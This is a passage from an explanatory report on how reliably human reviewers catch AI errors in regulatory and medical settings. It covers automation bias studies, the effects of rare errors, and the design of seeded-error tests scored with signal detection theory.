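Suppose an AI reads the 100 dossiers from the kappa example and flags the same 10 as the first reviewer. It gets a perfect score when tested against the first reviewer's answers, but finds only half of the faulty dossiers when tested against the second reviewer's. If the testers drop the 10 dossiers that the reviewers disagreed about, the AI and both reviewers get perfect scores, but the test no longer includes the hard cases.

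Patent examination, though outside drug regulation, shows how much the choice of standard can matter. In *Low-Quality Patents in the eye of the Beholder*, de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) studied 408,133 inventions that at least two of the five major patent offices had examined. Their model gives each invention a fixed but unobserved merit and each office its own threshold for granting a patent. They count a difference between decisions as an examiner's mistake if merit, thresholds and the details of the application don't explain it. Fewer than 10% of the patents each office granted were mistakes by its own threshold, but the share was as high as 19% at some offices by the threshold of Japan, the strictest office.

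The researchers inferred these mistakes from the model because they did not have two examiners in the same office judge the same application. They also assumed that each office's examiners are right on average, so if all of them made the same error, the model would count it as part of the office's standard.

Researchers have also used FDA reviewers' judgements as a reference standard. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* checks journal articles about drug trials against the FDA medical reviewers' interpretations. One article concluded that milnacipran, a fibromyalgia drug, significantly improved pain, but the FDA's review found no significant effect on pain alone. Whether an AI that repeated the article's conclusion was graded as correct would depend on which of the two was the reference standard.

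A vote does not necessarily settle a disagreement among pathologists about a liver biopsy or among the FDA's outside advisers. In 2018 an advisory committee supported the drug volanesorsen by 12 votes to 8, but the FDA did not approve it. The FDA's decision differed from the committee's vote in 25 of 207 votes on initial approvals between 2010 and 2021, including this one, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. An AI that recommended approving volanesorsen would have agreed with the committee's majority but not with the FDA.

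A flawed reference standard distorts the reviewer's score as well as the AI's. If the standard is wrong about 5% of outputs, a perfect AI scores only 95%. If the standard treats an incorrect AI output as correct, the test counts a reviewer's valid correction as a false override.

### How much protection does a human check give?

The protection that human review provides depends on who does the review and when, so a validation plan that only calls for human review doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection. Suppose the physicians at a company catch between 40% and 80% of AI errors, and the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. Between 10 and 30 errors would be missed, depending on who was on duty. Reporting only an average detection rate of 60% would hide that range, so the company should report the spread too.

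Pressure on the whole organisation can also affect decisions. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* cites research which found that, after a 1992 law on drug review, the FDA's approval decisions clustered just before its deadlines. This clustering was associated with more safety problems once the drugs were on sale. The research does not show that any individual reviewer became careless.

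A second reviewer adds less protection if both tend to miss the same errors. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 16%. If they miss exactly the same errors, they still miss 40%. A company that trains its reviewers to think alike may therefore gain consistency but lose some of the benefit of a second reviewer.

### Legitimate disagreement

Some disagreement between reviewers may be sound scientific judgement. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the FDA's published files on 174 new drugs it approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one recorded disagreement in 42 of the files, including 12 about whether to approve the drug. Only 18 of the 155 individual disagreements were between reviewers in the same discipline. The rest were between disciplines or involved the agency's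 leadership. A statistician and a physician who disagree may be weighing different things. MacGregor and colleagues did not find the disagreements surprising and thought they probably reflected differing points of view. The files cover only approved drugs and omit disagreements that nobody wrote down.

*The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* argues that when a company has tested a drug without a randomised trial, whether to accept the remaining uncertainty about its effects is a matter of preference rather than science. If so, two reviewers could understand the evidence perfectly and still disagree about approval. Forcing them to agree would then hide a choice about how much uncertainty to accept.

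This reply is convincing for decisions about benefit and risk, but it does not justify all the variation above. An investigator's recent workload is not a reason to judge a plant differently, and a previous visit is not a reason to judge a restaurant differently. Experts also can't legitimately disagree about whether a cited study exists or whether a summary gives the right dose. A test of reviewers could use a single right answer for factual questions like these. It could accept a range of answers where informed experts differ about how to weigh the evidence, provided the reviewer gives reasons.

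## How often do reviewers miss AI errors, and why?

Researchers can count the AI errors that reviewers miss when a question has a single right answer. They have done this by giving professionals deliberately wrong AI advice and recording how many correct it. Most of the experiments below come from medicine, where participants had only minutes for each case, and none used a regulatory dossier. They are therefore better evidence of why people miss errors than of how many an FDA scientist would miss.

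### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. For every image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and that the first 10 images served to make it credible.

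When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. These last three figures are detection rates. The false override rate is about 20%, the share of images that radiologists rated wrongly despite a right suggestion. The last column of this table shows the residual error, calculated by putting both rates into the formula with 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the set of 40.

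| Radiologists | Detection rate | False override rate | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 30% | 38.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 30% | 35.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 30% | 28.7% |

On these figures, the two less experienced groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion, and the very experienced group was barely more accurate than the supposed AI. Some of the false overrides are probably ordinary disagreement, since two radiologists can put the same image in neighbouring categories without any AI. Some of the misses may be mistakes the radiologists would have made alone, because the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones but didn't compare either with unaided reading.

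In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers correctly called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, one unusually cautious person could shift a group's result, but the inexperienced readers' mistakes clearly came from the AI.

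Written advice from a language model is closer to what Elsa produces. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of how far physicians defer to ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

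Physicians given flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. They averaged 73.3% on a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9%. These averages also include cases with sound advice, so they don't measure how often physicians detected errors. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, physicians in the first group were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That would still overstate how many errors they caught, since a physician who never opened ChatGPT's recommendation could reach the right diagnosis without noticing that the advice was wrong.

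A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. All the physicians were shown the flawed recommendations, but half also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured warning light for each recommendation. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Because similar physicians did better when shown where to look, lack of medical knowledge does not explain all of the misses.

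### Distrust and selective trust

Not every experiment finds that people trust AI too much. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

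Participants followed the two AIs at the same low rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that this was algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias.

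The professionals rejected much of the generic AI's advice but still absorbed its bias. Participants without AI somewhat favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI favoured men. A regulator that tracked only how often its staff departed from an AI's advice could therefore mistake frequent departures for independent judgement. EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's own account of the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

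The study cannot provide a detection rate, because neither applicant in a pair was clearly the right choice. The generic AI was also the more accurate of the two AIs at predicting performance (about 91% against 85%), so a participant who followed it may have put accuracy before fairness rather than missed an error. In interviews, some participants said they put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own sense of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

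People may also accept AI advice only when it fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose work on public-sector decisions Gaudeul and colleagues cite, showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In a second experiment, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again the source of the prediction made no significant difference. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, run with Dutch civil servants soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc thought the scandal had made the officials more alert to discrimination.

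A drug reviewer might believe, for example, that a whole class of drugs damages the liver. The reviewer would then tend to catch an AI summary that wrongly reported no liver damage from a drug in that class, and to accept one that wrongly reported damage. A single detection rate would hide this difference by averaging the two kinds of error.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments as their own. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's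 help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that physicians were not copying the assessments wholesale, but the trial did not plant errors for them to find, and the classifier might miss a few wrong details carried over from the chatbot.

### Automation bias and anchoring

The simplest explanation for a missed error is automation bias, meaning that the reviewer relied on the AI and missed an error they could have found by checking. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with a task that anyone could do. Participants decided whether a fictitious patient had a fictitious disease by judging whether an image of an invented tissue sample had more dark or light cells. The closest split was 60 to 40. In the third experiment, with 243 people, those helped by a systematically biased AI made more errors than those who worked alone. A warning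 about AI errors reduced the harm but did not remove it. Both groups saw the same images, so difficulty cannot explain the extra errors.

Anchoring has a similar result, but an anchored reviewer does check the AI's answer. They start from that answer and do not move far enough away from it. Suppose an AI summary describes a side effect as mild. A reviewer showing automation bias would file the summary unread. An anchored reviewer would read the case reports, find two patients who went to hospital, and change "mild" only to "mild to moderate". The behavior of the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study fits anchoring, because the false AI marks shifted their ratings across the whole scale of suspicion. It is hard to be sure, since the final ratings do not show whether the readers looked closely first.

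The two causes need different responses. More time would help a reviewer who has not checked at all, but it may do little for one who has already read the case reports with the AI's answer in mind. Anchoring is also not specific to machines. The participants who treated an algorithm's prediction and an expert's alike may have been responding to seeing a prediction, whoever made it. If so, quality staff who approve procedures a colleague drafted are also prone to anchoring, although the colleague's mistakes may be easier to predict.

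A reviewer can also miss an error without following the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with radiology residents, records automation bias when a resident repeats the AI's wrong answer. If the AI calls a malignant image benign and the resident chooses the intermediate category, the resident has not repeated the error, but the patient would still get the wrong category. A study that reports only the rate of automation bias can therefore make reviewers look better than their detection rate would.

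### When errors are rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This can happen because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find.

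The effect also occurs among experts at work. In 2013 Wolfe, with Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Studies of wrong AI advice usually contain far more errors than a usable AI tool would make. The share of wrong suggestions was 30% in the second set of mammograms and 50% in the flawed cases given to physicians. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, likewise used one cancer for every healthy examination in a study of radiologists with AI support. Researchers do this because rare errors make experiments expensive. At an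 error rate of 2%, a reviewer would have to check 2,500 outputs to encounter 50 errors.

The radiologists' figures can be used to estimate how much a company would underestimate missed errors if it ignored this effect. Suppose a company tests its physicians on side-effect reports, half of which the AI has misclassified, and they catch 88% of the errors. In daily use the AI misclassifies about 20 of every 1,000 reports, so the company expects its physicians to miss 2.4 of those errors. If their detection rate falls to 70% because errors are now rare, they will miss 6.

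A reviewer who wants stronger evidence before reporting an error will also wrongly change fewer correct outputs. The false override rate may therefore fall along with the detection rate, and if the AI is very accurate, the final document could be no worse. It is less clear how far the effect applies to text. A radiologist scans an image for something that may not be there, while someone reviewing a summary can check each statement in turn. But a reviewer who skims the summary for anything odd is doing something much closer to visual search.

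### Time and the cost of checking

Reviewers with other work to do have to decide how closely to check each output. In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affected both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

Workload matters more as AI gets faster. If the six-minute task that Makary described needs half a day of proper checking, AI still saves most of the original time. But a manager who plans on six minutes will give the reviewer several more tasks that day, and checking is the easiest part of each task to shorten.

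The time a check takes also depends on what the reviewer has to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer can compare a dose in a summary with the trial report in a minute. For the toxicology summary that Musser described, reading all 103 papers at 20 minutes each would take more than 34 hours, so the reviewer is likely to do only the quick check that the papers exist.

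For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee AI agents that write code. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that it was correct, although code can pass its tests and still not work. The researchers describe the developers' aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, so other workplaces may differ. But the developers were well-resourced specialists who used these agents every week, and reviewers with less experience of AI would probably find reviewing its work harder.

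Fluent writing may cause reviewers to miss more errors because it lacks the signs that usually prompt a check. A colleague who was unsure of the facts might write a clumsy sentence, but a language model can write a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent and confident language increases automation bias, but found that none of the studies it covered had tested this directly.

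### What the AI leaves out

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they give the reviewer no statement to check. Suppose an AI summarises a trial in 50 true statements but leaves out the one participant who died of liver failure. A reviewer who checks every statement against the trial report will find no mistake. The reviewer has to read the report independently, or already know that such a summary should mention the liver, to notice the death.

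Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the effect in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them to most events but missed a few. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events it missed, while students with the aid responded correctly to 59%. The instruments displayed everything the students needed, so those with the aid missed events mainly because they had stopped checking the instruments themselves.

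Vicente and Matute, by contrast, found no significant difference between an AI that raised false alarms and one that overlooked disease. But their participants could see the whole tissue sample in both cases, whereas a reviewer working from a summary sees only what the AI included.

Omissions are also easy to leave out of a test, because it is simpler to change a dose in a summary and count who notices than to decide everything a good summary should contain. The trials with physicians planted wrong recommendations, and a reviewer who catches such errors might still approve a summary that omits the death.

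### Losing the skill

People can get worse at catching errors if AI does the work that kept them in practice. A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres followed doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. After they had become used to AI, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

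FDA investigators' recent workload is linked to the outcome of their factory inspections. This is also weak evidence that judgement depends on recent practice, although it did not involve AI. If judgement does depend on recent practice, a scientist who reads AI summaries for two years may be less able to judge the original studies when they return to them.

Reviewers can also learn the AI's mistakes. In an earlier experiment described by Vicente and Matute (2026), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after the AI was gone. They had been able to do the task well without help, so they had picked up a new bias rather than lost an ability. If the FDA changed models, scientists who had picked up a bias from the old one, such as treating a certain type of study as minor, might wrongly correct the new model where it did better.

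### Does expertise protect?

Experience helps, but how much varies from study to study. The very experienced radiologists caught wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still missed over half. In the aneurysm study, the very experienced readers' results did not change. One possible reason for the difference is that an expert can see that a marked blood vessel is harmless, while choosing between two BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement, so a suggestion can have more influence.

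The people who gain most from AI may also be the most exposed to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggested diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. An agency that gave AI to its newest staff to help them catch up would get the largest benefit, but also the largest loss when the model was wrong.

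Expertise is also specific to a subject. A toxicologist with 20 years at the FDA may be a beginner at trial statistics, so seniority is a poor guide to whether someone can catch a particular error in an AI summary. Knowledge of AI is separate from subject expertise. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but the flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

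### From the clinic to the regulator

FDA reviewers have weeks, colleagues and the source files, while the participants in these experiments mostly had none of these. The source files make the most difference. Reviewers can look up a dose, a date or a citation and be certain of the answer, whereas a radiologist has nowhere to look up the right BI-RADS category. Detection rates for such facts could therefore be far higher than the 20–46% in the mammography experiment, if reviewers open the files. To assess the quality of a study or the seriousness of a side effect, reviewers must largely rely on judgment, as radiologists do.

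Reviewers have less time than the weeks suggest, because those weeks cover a whole application. If AI contributes 1,000 statements and a reviewer spends four 40-hour weeks only checking them, each statement gets just under 10 minutes. The physicians in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes a case. TechDispatch (2025), a publication on human oversight, calls on organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review". Whether they have done so depends on the time available for each output rather than the deadline.

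Colleagues help most when they examine the evidence separately. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. A statistician and a physician who both start from the same AI summary may miss whatever it omits, despite their different training. If the statistician works from the trial data instead, the two have a good chance of finding a mistake in the summary when they compare conclusions.

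Real decisions also have consequences that an exercise lacks. A scientist whose name is on a review and who may have to defend it to a company's lawyers has more reason to check than a volunteer with an invented patient. The clinic trial in which physicians' notes did not change was one of the few to observe doctors treating real patients, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence uses written cases. On the other hand, errors at work are rarer than in any of these experiments, nobody has told the reviewer to expect them, and the work goes on for years rather than an afternoon.

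## How can planted errors test whether reviewers catch mistakes?

An employer can measure its reviewers' detection rate only if it knows which AI outputs are wrong. To ensure this, it can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the material they review. The experiments on radiologists and physicians used the same idea, but an employer can test its own staff on the kind of files they normally review, with the usual deadlines.

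*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests as ways to show that a company meets the European Union's requirements for human oversight. A checklist would be easier, and an auditor might use one to confirm that overseers have had training and have a way to stop the system. A test would show whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A company could satisfy every item on a checklist without knowing whether its reviewers have that impact.

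### Designing the test

Suppose a drug company uses a language model to summarise trial reports, and its physicians check the summaries. The testers first list the AI errors that matter and grade how serious each would be. One such error is misreading a trial's endpoint, the outcome the trial is meant to measure.

| Planted error | Example | Severity | What counts as a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
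| Invented citation | The summary cites a liver-safety study that does not exist | Major | The reviewer removes the citation and any claim that rests on it |
| Wrong number | A dose of 50 mg appears as 5 mg | Critical | The reviewer restores 50 mg |
| Omitted adverse event | The summary leaves out a participant who died of liver failure | Critical | The reviewer adds the death |
| Misread endpoint | The trial measured pain and function together, but the summary claims an effect on pain alone | Major | The reviewer states what the trial measured |

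These grades are only illustrative. If the invented study were the only evidence that the drug was safe for the liver, that error would be critical too. The testers should settle the grades before anyone takes the test, or they may be tempted to downgrade the errors their colleagues missed.

The testers build the files from real AI summaries. Two experts independently check every statement against the trial reports and correct any mistakes the AI made. The testers then alter a few statements, one detail at a time, keeping the AI's style. They delete the death from the summary but leave it in the trial report, where a reviewer can find it.

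It helps to make two versions of each file, with the same statement wrong in one and right in the other, and to give each reviewer only one version. If reviewers flag the statement more often when it is wrong, the difficulty of the passage cannot be the reason.

Reviewers work through the files without knowing which statements contain planted errors. For each planted error, the testers record whether the reviewer flagged it and whether the correction was right. They also record every correct statement that the reviewer flagged or changed. A physician who notices that 5 mg looks wrong but wrongly changes it to 500 mg has flagged the error without correcting it. A physician who queries a correct statement, looks it up and leaves it alone has spent time but has not made a false override. Recording flags and corrections separately shows whether reviewers fail to notice errors or fail to fix them.

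Testers must remove every planted error before anyone makes a real decision. It is safest to use copies of closed files, which cannot lead to a real decision. If the test uses live work, someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted errors and check off each one after restoring the original text. The reviewer should then check the restored text, because a planted error may have distracted them from a real one.

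Test files can also affect people outside the test. If a test file entered HALO, the FDA's document platform, Elsa could retrieve an invented study from the file and cite it to another reviewer. An FDA scientist who found a planted discrepancy might write to the company about it, so the testers would need to intercept the letter.

### Why catches are not enough

Suppose a test contains 20 planted errors and 80 correct statements, and a reviewer flags 14 of the errors and 8 of the correct statements. The reviewer has caught 70% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct statements. If the company counted only catches, the reviewer could score 100% by flagging all 100 statements, even though that would not show which ones were wrong.

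Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

The theory assumes that every statement arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong statements arouse more on average than true ones, but the levels overlap because some errors look plausible and some true statements look odd. The reviewer flags any statement that arouses more suspicion than a set threshold. Sensitivity, or d-prime (d′), is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by wrong statements and by true ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

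If a reviewer's suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and right statements, the testers can calculate both measures from the share of wrong statements the reviewer flags (H) and the share of right statements the reviewer flags (F). The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and higher shares give higher values.

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.8

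c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × [0.52 + (−1.28)] ≈ 0.38

The average wrong statement looks 1.8 standard deviations more suspicious to this reviewer than the average right one. The reviewer can tell the two kinds apart fairly well, but they overlap a good deal in how suspicious they look. The positive criterion means that the reviewer leans towards accepting statements and wants somewhat more evidence of a problem than a neutral reviewer would.

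| Reviewer | Wrong statements flagged | Right statements flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| Equally able, but flags more readily | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.38 |
| More able, with no leaning either way | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Flags nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.64 |

A test that counted only caught errors would rank the last reviewer highest, even though that reviewer cannot tell errors from correct work at all. It would also give the second and third reviewers the same score.

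The company should respond differently to a low d′ than to a high criterion. A reviewer with a low d′ may need more knowledge of the subject or easier access to the trial reports. A reviewer with a high d′ who misses errors because of a high criterion may only need to hear that the company wants more queries. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as the overseers, similarly argues that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge has become better at detecting errors or more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises studies of AI assistance that report only accuracy or agreement with the AI, because neither measure would reveal a shift in how much evidence people require.

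There is no single best criterion. If a share *e* of statements are wrong, and missing an error is *m* times as bad as flagging a right statement, the theory gives

best c = ln[(1 − *e*) / (*e* × *m*)] / d′

When 5% of statements are wrong, *m* is 10 and d′ is 1.8, the best criterion is about 0.36, almost exactly the one the reviewer in the example uses. In the test, 20% of statements are wrong, so the best criterion drops to about −0.5. A sensible reviewer who realised this would flag more statements during the test than at work.

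*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models when people should take an AI's advice, likewise concludes that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can do harm when the AI is less accurate. The paper gives the criterion the opposite sign, so a negative value means a tendency to accept. Anyone who reports a criterion should therefore say which sign means a tendency to accept.

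The formulas fail for a perfect score, because z(1) is infinite. One remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of statements, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. A reviewer who flags all 20 errors then gets 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

### How many errors a test needs

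Twenty planted errors give only a rough idea of a reviewer's ability. If the reviewer catches 14, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The interval for d′ runs from about 1.1 to 2.5. Estimating a detection rate near 70% to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 planted errors.

If a company only wants to show that a reviewer meets a minimum standard, such as detecting at least 90% of errors, it can plant 29 errors. The reviewer must catch all of them to show this with 95% confidence, because someone who detected exactly 90% of errors would catch all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). If the company wants to allow one miss, it needs to plant 46 errors.

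Failing a test that requires finding all 29 planted errors is weak evidence of incompetence, although passing it is good evidence of competence. Even a reviewer who detects 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, so a company that suspended everyone who failed would lose many of its best reviewers.

Measuring false overrides requires an even larger sample. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer corrects 60% of its errors, review adds more errors than it removes once the reviewer wrongly changes more than about 1.2% of correct statements. To show with 95% confidence that the false override rate is below 1.2%, testers would need a reviewer to check roughly 250 correct statements without wrongly changing any.

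All these numbers are for one kind of error. A reviewer who catches all 15 invented citations in a test and none of its 5 omissions scores 75%, and that score alone doesn't show that the reviewer missed every omission. Showing 90% detection separately for each of the four kinds of error in the table would take at least 116 planted errors.

Testing more reviewers on the same errors helps less than the number of results suggests. Ten reviewers who each look for the same 29 errors produce 290 results, but if one error is unusually well hidden, all ten may miss it. Spreading a larger variety of errors across the reviewers is better. The company can then estimate how well the department catches errors, though it will not have enough results to judge each reviewer.

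### Inspectors of injectable drugs

Drug makers already use planted defects to test human checkers. Inspectors check every container in a batch of injectable medicine for particles and other faults, and they miss some. *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (Knapp and Kushner, 1980) sets out what the industry calls the Knapp method, which gives each container a probability of detection instead of assuming that a defect is either visible or not.

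A3P (2023), an industry association, describes one such study. Five inspectors examined the same set of containers 10 times each, giving 50 results per container. Containers rejected at least 70% of the time formed a "reject zone", those rejected less than 30% of the time formed an "acceptance zone", and the rest formed a grey zone. The study then measured the inspectors' performance on the containers in the reject zone.

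A company could grade the difficulty of AI errors in much the same way, by showing them to a panel and counting how many people catch each one. It would need more people than the vial test, because vials look much alike, but a physician who has found an invented study once will remember it. The panel should not decide what counts as an error, because an invented study is false even if every reviewer misses it, whereas a particle that inspectors hardly ever see may be small enough to accept.

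To qualify inspectors, manufacturers test each one on a mix of good and defective containers. An inspector might have to reject at least 70% of the defective ones and no more than 30% of the good ones, in three separate runs, and requalify every year. According to *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)*, the test should allow for worst-case conditions such as fatigue under the EU's manufacturing rules. If inspectors normally work for 30 minutes between breaks, the test should last as long. Reviewers of AI output could similarly take their test late in the day, with their usual number of summaries to check.

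ISPE, an engineering society for the drug industry, compared qualification tests of this kind and judged that simple pass-fail tests are not statistically valid. Those tests have no fixed number of trials, while the Knapp method generally uses 10 per inspector and a newer alternative called 3A generally uses three.

The thresholds do not transfer to documents. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals* explains that a higher probability of detection brings more rejections of good containers, and manufacturers can tolerate quite a few because each one wastes only a single container. But a reviewer who wrongly changes a correct statement adds an error to the file. If an AI made 50 errors in 1,000 statements, a reviewer who corrected 70% of them and wrongly changed 30% of the correct statements would leave 300 errors, 285 of them new.

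Another objection is that such tests contain far too many errors. *New Q&A concerning Visual Inspection* puts the usual share of defective containers in a qualification set at about 10–20%, whereas a good AI tool might be wrong 2% of the time, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Signal detection theory offers a partial reply. To the extent that reviewers respond to rare errors by demanding more evidence before they flag a statement, their criterion changes but their d′ does not. If the reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 moved from a criterion of 0.38 to 1.0, the share of errors flagged would fall from 70% to 46%, and the share of right statements flagged from 10% to 3%. The testers could therefore assume the same d′ in everyday work, but they would still have to measure the reviewer's criterion there.

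### False threats in airport baggage

Airports avoid the problem by planting threats rarely, during ordinary work. Software projects an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report it, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was false, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes a similar message for screeners who miss the image.

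Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million false threats and 728 screeners. The system planted a false threat in 2.9% of bags. A company could plant errors at the same rate, but a physician who checked 50 statements a day would see only between one and two of them a day, and would need about 14 weeks to see 100.

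Those 100 errors would not be enough to rank physicians fairly. Buser and colleagues calculated the test's reliability, which here means the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. It took about 100 false threats per screener to reach 0.7, a level they consider adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, which took 214 on average. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, predicts how reliability *r* changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

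new reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

The formula fitted the airport's data well. For a test with 20 planted errors instead of 100, *k* is 0.2 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.32. If physicians differed as much as these screeners did, about two-thirds of the variation in their scores on such a test would be due to chance.

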